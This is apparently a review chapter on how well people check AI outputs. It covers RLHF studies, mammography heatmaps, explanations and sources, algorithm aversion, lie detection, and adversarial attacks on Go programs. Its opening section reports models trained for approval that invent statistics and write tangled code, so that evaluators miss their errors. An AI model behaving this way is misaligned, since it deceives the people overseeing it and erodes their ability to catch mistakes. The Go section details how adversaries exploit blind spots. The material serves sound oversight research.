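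| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the share of errors that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their judgments were wrong more than half the time.

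The evaluators did not know which outputs came from a trained model, and nobody saw the same question twice. They put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs, using the full three minutes on questions and slightly more time and tests on programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct rather than winning approval, it became more accurate and its errors misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not RLHF in general.

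The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but its inventions were more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which readers noticed.

The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but had an error that was easy to find.

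These effects may not be the same size in other settings. Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and only ten people judged the programs. The programming reward was also cruder than a real one, because it was explicitly based on passing two easy tests. People with more time might have caught more errors. The correct answers on QuALITY came from readers without a time limit, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge the answers of an AI that outperforms careful readers.

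Automatic detection may not catch the errors that people miss. Other researchers had almost perfectly identified flawed programs written by a deliberately sabotaged model by examining its internal activity, but a similar method did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues trained.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

A heatmap explains an image-reading AI's output by colouring the parts of the image that most influenced it. In an experiment published in 2026, heatmaps helped radiologists reject wrong advice, which they followed about half as often as they did without heatmaps.

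In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Each radiologist read the whole set without AI, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The AI assigned each mammogram a category on a scale of suspicion. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

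For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. For the other half, they decided first and could then revise.

| Altered recommendations | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Led to a wrong revision when shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps. They followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations when first shown them without heatmaps, and 20.0% with heatmaps. The two most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps, and still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with them. On cases with unaltered recommendations, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so the radiologists do not seem to have become suspicious of all the AI's recommendations.

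The heatmap session always came last, though, so the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. They may have remembered some of the images, or learned from the second session that the AI was often wrong. The fixed order may therefore explain part of the difference, as in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues.

The way the researchers inserted the errors may also have made them easier to catch. They altered the recommendation, but the heatmap apparently still came from the original model. A radiologist might therefore have noticed a mismatch, such as a bright patch over a suspicious area next to advice that the breast looked less worrying. When an AI makes a natural error, its recommendation and heatmap come from the same mistaken analysis and may well agree. The heatmap can still expose the error if it highlights the wrong area, but probably not if the AI found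 the right area and misclassified it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that an explanation can help people reject wrong advice, but weaker evidence that heatmaps would do so in a clinic. Pesapane, who led the experiment, has since warned trainees that a heatmap shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises them to treat the heatmap as a prompt to look again.

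### Opposing arguments, sources and contradictions

One possible remedy for the persuasiveness of one-sided explanations is to show people both sides. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one group saw ChatGPT's argument that the claim was true next to its argument that the claim was false, with no overall verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it got right.

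By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so showing both sides lowers overall accuracy by about 6 percentage points. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict did at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. But workers who read only the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those shown both sides when ChatGPT was wrong (54%) and somewhat better when it was right (79%).

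Showing people arguments for both sides has limited value when a model can argue well for the false one. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated this ranking as fact when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it, and some workers believed the wrong argument. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two best answers, but this had a similar weakness because it helped mainly on questions the model had already answered correctly.

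Links to sources did better in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. On their own, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of correct ones by 6. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither.

Even with links alone, participants caught 31.8% of errors and rejected 26.6% of correct answers. At those rates, they would have lowered the accuracy of any system that was right more than about 55% of the time. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 69% with links, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. The most persuasive display would have scored highest, but still below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

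Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links, though people who click may already be more careful. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant sources would give readers nothing to check the answer against and might still make it look trustworthy.

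Contradictions within an explanation are an easier clue to use, since readers need no other information to spot them. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained one. In the clearest case, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The first figure comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

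Contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which workers in Si and colleagues' study correctly rejected a wrong explanation. For example, ChatGPT said the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York was false, but then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would make some wrong answers much easier to refute. It would help less with a model trained for approval, since such training made the arguments that Wen and colleagues' model gave for wrong answers more consistent.

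## Why people reject correct advice: algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Persuasive explanations lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs, but reviewers can also lower accuracy by rejecting correct ones. Psychologists have reported two seemingly conflicting findings about advice from algorithms. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose a less accurate human forecaster instead. In experiments on algorithm appreciation, people gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

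### Betting against an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. Some participants used application details to forecast how well business students had done. Others ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

In four of the experiments, participants saw the model's forecasts, human forecasts, both, or neither, along with the correct answers for any forecasts they saw. They then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was someone else.

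People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. But in all four experiments, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. They were also less likely to bet on it, although in one experiment this difference could be due to chance.

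The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people started with unrealistic expectations. Participants with no experience of the airline task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about two. However, seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human's larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one.

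### Giving more weight to an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards advice. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and could then revise their estimate. The weight on advice is:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In each experiment below, everyone received the same advice, an average of many people's estimates, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully describe it as coming either from people or from an algorithm.

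| Task | Participants | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

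People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the right weights were about 0.5 for the person, whose guess is as good as the participant's own, and 1 for the algorithm. By that standard, participants showed both algorithm appreciation and automation neglect, and they underused the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

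Someone who respects algorithms can still override a correct one, even after giving its advice some weight. Suppose a physician treats patients whose chance of having a disease is above 50%. The physician thinks a patient's chance is 30%, and an AI estimates 90%. If the physician gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.45 and their own the remaining 0.55, their estimate rises to 57% and they treat the patient. If they give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30, theirs rises only to 48% and they don't. A physician who starts at 10% would reach only 46% even with the higher weight, and would still reject the advice.

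### Why both findings can be true

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen how well the algorithm performed. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had not seen the model's record generally preferred it to the human or were indifferent. The two sets of results therefore agree about how people treat an algorithm before they see its mistakes.

People's choices also depend on whether the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without showing them anyone's past performance. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but when it was their own estimate, only 66% did. But preferring one's own judgment cannot explain all algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the human forecaster was someone else.

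Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This accuracy comparison rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them.

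De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the kind of task as a difference between research on automation bias and research on algorithm aversion. Automation bias has mostly been studied in cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find out the right answer at the time. Algorithm aversion has mostly been studied in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster will make some mistakes. But forecasting alone does not produce aversion, since Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation for forecasts about songs and romantic dates.

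The studies also use different measures. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose once for all the upcoming forecasts, so participants could not follow the model on some and overrule it on others. Weight on advice allows partial agreement, which is closer to reviewing one case at a time. Neither measure counts correct outputs that people changed to wrong ones, so neither gives a wrongful override rate.

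### Letting people adjust the algorithm

People may object to an algorithm partly because they cannot step in when they think it has made a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control would reduce this objection.

In one experiment, 288 people forecast students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between their own forecasts and the model's. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% did.

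The amount of control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Those allowed to adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only five on average.

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who had to use it unchanged or not at all, because more of them used it. This does not show that their adjustments improved the model's forecasts. In a version of the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could freely change 10 of the 20 forecasts were much more likely to choose the model than people who could not change any, but did no better overall.

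A tight limit on adjustments protects correct outputs, but it also prevents people from fixing large errors. If reviewers can move a forecast by at most two percentiles, they can raise or lower the average error by at most two. Many decisions do not allow small changes. A radiologist, for example, either recalls a woman after a mammogram or does not. For these decisions, the nearest equivalent is a limit on the number of overrides.

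Letting people adjust a system's output makes most sense when they would otherwise refuse to use the system. If they already have to use it, their adjustments may only add errors. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes an earlier study by Kleinberg and Verschuere of software that could tell true statements from false ones with 69% accuracy. When people could overrule its judgments or adjust them within limits, accuracy fell to about chance.

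### Rejected accusations in a lie-detection experiment

The main experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* has the clearest gap between an AI's performance and that of its users. The 373 participants each judged ten written statements about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half the statements contained lies. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on each statement, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

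With the better AI, participants scored 76%, compared with 90% for the AI's own verdicts. If these figures are treated as accuracy, the formula for accuracy after review gives the wrongful override rate *w* for any correction rate *c*:

0.76 = 0.90(1 − *w*) + 0.10*c*

*w* = (0.14 + 0.10*c*) / 0.90

If participants corrected none of the AI's errors, *w* is 0.14/0.90, or about 16%. If they corrected all of them, it is 0.24/0.90, or about 27%. The true rate must lie between the two. Even the more favourable case, correcting every error while spoiling 27% of correct verdicts, gives a ratio of 3.75, far below the 9 needed to break even.

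The paper's discussion calls the 76% and 90% accuracy, but they are AUCs. An AUC depends on how the ratings rank the statements, so it can fall when people become less sure of a verdict without reversing it. Reduced certainty cannot explain the whole drop, because if participants had kept every verdict on the same side of zero, 89% of the verdicts would still have been right and the AUC could not have fallen below about 0.78. Some participants must have reversed the AI's verdicts, but the range of 16% to 27% is only a rough estimate of how often they did.

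The title's claim that people reject *confident* accusations is less secure. The researchers measured rejection as the distance between the participant's rating and the AI's. For accusations by the better AI, this distance grew from about 8 points when the AI was least confident to 26 when it was most confident. But an extreme rating leaves more room to disagree. Adding the average differences to the middle of each confidence range gives participants' approximate average ratings:

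| AI's distance from zero | Participants' rating when the AI said "lie" | Participants' rating when the AI said "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +13 |
| 15 | −3 | +19 |
| 25 | −10 | +21 |
| 35 | −9 | +26 |
| 45 | −19 | +30 |

Participants generally moved closer to the AI's verdict as its confidence rose, but they did not adopt it fully. They followed verdicts of lying less closely than verdicts of truthfulness. The data therefore fit a reluctance to accuse people better than a dislike of confident verdicts.

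The AI's confidence was also no guide to its accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants therefore lost no useful information by ignoring it.

Classic algorithm aversion probably does not explain the results, since participants received no feedback on which verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence probably played some part. On average, participants using the better AI rated their own ability to spot lies slightly above the AI's, although earlier research found that untrained people do no better than chance. Across both groups, people who rated their own ability more highly disagreed more with the AI, but the correlation was modest (0.34). Participants gave these ratings after the task, so disagreeing with the AI may have influenced how they rated themselves.

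### Other explanations for wrongful overrides

The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed rejected a smaller share of the AI's flags by the second year. If seeing errors were the main reason for overrides, they should have rejected a larger share as they saw more of the system's mistakes.

Many overrides may reflect a general tendency to underuse advice, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues note that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving about halfway would normally make them more accurate. A reviewer who rejects correct AI output may treat a colleague's opinion the same way. To show that people distrust AI specifically, researchers also have to present the same output under a human label. Sossavi and colleagues made a similar comparison with mammograms and found little evidence that distrust of AI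 explained the dismissed cancers.

Overconfidence as an explanation has better experimental support. In one of the 2015 experiments, all participants saw the model's forecasts and their own before choosing between them. Some earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer, a fairly easy target. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants with stricter payment rules, and less likely to choose the model. Their confidence in the model was about the same, so people can reject an algorithm without having less confidence in it.

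Reviewers may also override because one kind of mistake seems worse to them. Suppose a false accusation does *F* units of harm and a missed lie does *M*. Someone who thinks a statement is a lie with probability *p* should make the accusation only if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If 89% of an AI's accusations are right and the reviewer has no other information, rejecting all of them makes sense only when a false accusation is more than about eight times as harmful as a missed lie. Participants in the lie-detection experiment were not told what would happen to the people they accused, so nobody can tell whether they were weighing these harms.

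One-sided overrides also occur without any algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Liability could push reviewers toward either accepting or rejecting advice, since a physician may have to justify following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice. Albright's study of bail suggests that following a recommendation can partly protect a judge from blame. Participants in the laboratory experiments rejected good advice even though they faced no such consequences, so fear of liability is not necessary for people to override. However, these experiments cannot show how much liability contributes to overrides in a hospital or court.

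Finally, a reviewer may have information that the AI lacks. In real work, this can often justify rejecting the AI's advice, as with the child-welfare staff who had heard the call. It cannot justify the choices in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because the participants and the model had the same information. Extra information can also lead reviewers to override correct advice, as may have happened with many of the bail judges and with the mammogram readers who dismissed cancers at arbitration.

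## Go: blind spots in superhuman programs found by adversarial search

The best Go programs are much stronger than any professional, but in some positions they make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Researchers found these positions by training another program to look for them. Go otherwise looks like an even clearer case for deferring to the machine than the forecasting tasks that Dietvorst and colleagues used, because the programs are so strong and both players see the whole board.

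Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A player who loses a large group usually loses the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

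KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then builds a tree of continuations, adding one position at a time. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

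average estimated result + α × (network's probability for the move) × √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

Here *N* is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, *n* is the number that follow the move in question, and α sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. The more the search explores a move, the more likely KataGo is to play it.

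KataGo's strength depends largely on how much it searches per move, counted in visits. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network also guides the search, so if it rates a doomed group as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that without search, their version of KataGo played like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits, it played better than any person. At 512 visits, its estimated rating was about 650 points above that of the top human player, equivalent to winning about 98% of games. They based these estimates on a chain of comparisons with other programs, starting from one that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The estimates rely on the assumption that a player who beats a strong player will also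 beat weaker ones.

### An adversary that beats KataGo and loses to novices

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply copy KataGo's style.

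The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked the tactic with a fixed rule and repeated the adversary's training.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting far above the threshold for superhuman play. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

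To win, the adversary builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. Anyone relying on that estimate to decide when to step in would get no useful warning.

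The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on an online server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked as a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Novices therefore beat an adversary that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals, so the assumption behind the rating estimates fails for this opponent.

More search helps, but not reliably. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five harder positions, taken from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

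### Why rings cause trouble

Wu suggested an explanation in comments on the 2023 online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works when the stones form a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have 12 or 18, and so seem safe.

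To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted. It had little need to learn this in training because large rings that are not already safe are rare. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In many positions, breaking the ring while leaving the surrounding fight much the same also corrected KataGo's assessment. Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

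### People learn the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot, which another person had set up on the online server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional win virtually every game against anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

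Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo for about three years before the attack. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, and they themselves learned of it only when their adversary used it. Someone may have noticed KataGo misjudging a ring without realising that an opponent could produce the situation at will.

Timbers and colleagues had been training adversaries against a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, and won 65% of games at 800 visits. They may have found a different weakness. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack noted that the Timbers team's example position did not look like the result of capturing a large ring. Without full game records, it is unclear whether the two weaknesses are the same.

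Ordinary play had exposed other weaknesses in Go programs. They often misjudged ladders, which are long chases across the board that beginners learn early, and made mistakes in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu gave KataGo a separate ladder calculation and trained it on many variations of the opening. Ladders and the Flying Dagger come up often enough for players to notice a program's mistakes. Large rings are so rare that a person might review hundreds of KataGo's games without seeing one, but an adversary that wins by making rings produces one in almost every game.

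Search found the error, but people could then recognise it in new positions because the adversary had found a general strategy. If it had found only a fixed sequence of moves, Pelrine could have memorised them, but they would not have helped him against a program that replied differently.

### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-picked positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

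Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They judged each defence by training new attackers against the finished program, because a defence that stops only known attacks offers little protection against an opponent who can look for new ones.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
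|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-picked positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same program, different kind of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same program, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
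| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. Each attacker's share includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

Against the version of KataGo trained on hand-picked positions, most of the successful attackers made new kinds of ring, such as a larger, longer one. People can defend against all of these in the same way, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned about one kind to another. The attacker that won 91% of its games instead set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

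For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits, but a further round of training produced the attacker that won 42% of games. The defence made some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo also became weaker at ordinary Go and lost 66% of games to the undefended 2022 version at equal visits.

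The third defence tested whether the vulnerability came from using convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that does not have to pass information between neighbouring points on the board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

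This result suggests that Wu's explanation is incomplete, though he had said he did not know how a transformer would do. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is to blame, because a program that plays only against itself rarely meets situations it does not create. However, the attack on the transformer took a fair amount of compute relative to its target, and a much larger transformer might do better.

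The transformer program also seems to have had the old trouble with the Flying Dagger opening, since its training did not include Wu's special positions. The professional Ryan Li played the opening against it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later ones. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work as a general defence. In their second defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

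### Proving a program wrong

An exact solver does not need to play better than a Go program to show that the program has misjudged a position. In a life-and-death problem, the question is whether a player can save a particular group whatever the opponent does. To prove that the group can live, the solver builds a tree with one good move for the defender at each turn and every relevant reply by the opponent. The proof is complete if every branch ends with the group safe from capture, and a simple program that knows the rules can check each branch.

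The main difficulty is the number of possible replies. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, analysed solvers that identify the part of the board that matters. If the defender's winning moves depend only on what happens inside that zone, the solver can skip opposing moves outside it because they cannot change the result. The better of two solvers settled 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the Go master Cho Chikun within five minutes each.

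For one of these problems, the book gives a single correct first move, but the solver proved that another also works. The proof showed that the solver's own neural network had misjudged the first two moves of both solutions. A Go player who accepts the proof need not decide whether the master or the network has better judgment.

A proof covers only the question that someone has set. In another problem, the solver chose a move that keeps the group alive but with less territory, which the book counts as a failure. The solvers also handle local fights rather than whole games, and Shih and colleagues did not use them to test KataGo. In principle, a proof that a ring cannot escape capture would refute KataGo's 99% estimate, even if the person presenting the proof could never beat KataGo in a normal game.

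### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program that strong amateurs can beat is not superhuman. One commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a similar program had found using a lot of computing power. Someone who could question a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times might also find a way to beat him, and it would be debatable who had really won.

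The post's author replied that players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and still have to apply what they learn at the board. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit. This second point is stronger, because the adversary that beat KataGo was a weak player.

Much of the disagreement goes away once average and worst-case strength have separate names. Let *W*(*o*) be a program's win rate against opponent *o*, and *P*(*o*) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then:

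average strength = sum of *P*(*o*) × *W*(*o*) over all opponents

worst-case strength = lowest *W*(*o*) among the opponents considered

Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the attack. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the program's average win rate is still 98.9%. If everyone learns it, the average falls to 3%, although the program has not changed. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents but played worse than an amateur against those who knew the attack.

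Tseng and colleagues propose a standard closer to human review. A program is not "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could choose moments at which to let a person of ordinary skill make the program's decisions, and that person would consistently and knowingly get a much better result. None of the programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time.

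The definition leaves the observer to decide when to intervene, which is the hardest part of review. An amateur who replaced every odd-looking move would make KataGo much weaker, but one who knows about rings of stones could watch for them and intervene only when one appears.

### How far the Go results apply elsewhere

The people who beat KataGo steered it towards a mistake they already knew about, whereas a radiologist or programmer checking an AI system's output has to recognise whatever mistakes turn up. The win rates therefore don't measure what share of the errors KataGo makes in ordinary play a person would catch.

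The researchers could also query KataGo's network without limit, and the copies they attacked were not updated after losses. Many real systems limit access or change over time. This protects them only partly, because an attack developed on an open system can also work on a closed one. The adversary trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo, both set to play at a superhuman level. Pelrine beat Leela Zero and the online bot without needing access to their networks.

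The rules of Go determine the winner of each game automatically, so the adversary received a reliable signal after each of its million attempts. No comparable score exists for a diagnosis or an essay. If human approval were the signal, the search could find the weak points of the human evaluators, as happened with the language models that Wen and colleagues trained. Adversarial search is easier to apply to tasks with a dependable automatic check, such as writing a mathematical proof or a program with a complete specification. Even on those tasks, it may work less well than in Go, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually easy to attack.

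## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives one study for each case, except for mammography and risk scores, which have two each. An empty cell means the study did not report the result.

| Case and study | AI more accurate than the reviewers? | Type of error | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | People with AI better than AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Agarwal and colleagues) | Than 78% of them | Natural | | | Not when the AI's probability was near zero |
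| Mammography, AI prompts (Taib and colleagues) | | Natural, selected | 39% of missed cancers | | |
| Mammography, second readers (Sossavi and colleagues) | No | Natural | 48% | 5% | Yes |
| Kidney diagnosis (Bentegeac and colleagues) | Yes (77% v 37%) | Natural | about 60% | about 44% | No (57.5% v 77.1%) |
| Child-welfare hotline (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | | Natural (software fault) | 43% of wrong flags | up to 34% | |
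| Bail (Angelova and colleagues) | Than 90% of judges | Natural | | | For 10% of judges |
| Code assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | | Natural, half of those shown | 49% | 26% | Yes (61% v 50%) |
| Question answering (Xu and colleagues) | Yes (69% v 50%) | Natural | 29% | 40% | No |
| Fact-checking with explanations (Si and colleagues) | Yes (78% v 59%) | Natural | 35% | 13% | No (74% v 78%) |
| Lie detection (*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*) | Yes (89% v about chance) | Inserted | | about 16–27% | No |
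| Go (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, in ordinary play | Found by search | | | |

The percentages for kidney diagnosis are estimates from the published counts. The row for second readers combines readings that followed an AI with readings that followed a person. In the question-answering study, people never saw the model's answers, so that row shows what would have happened if their own answers had always replaced the model's.

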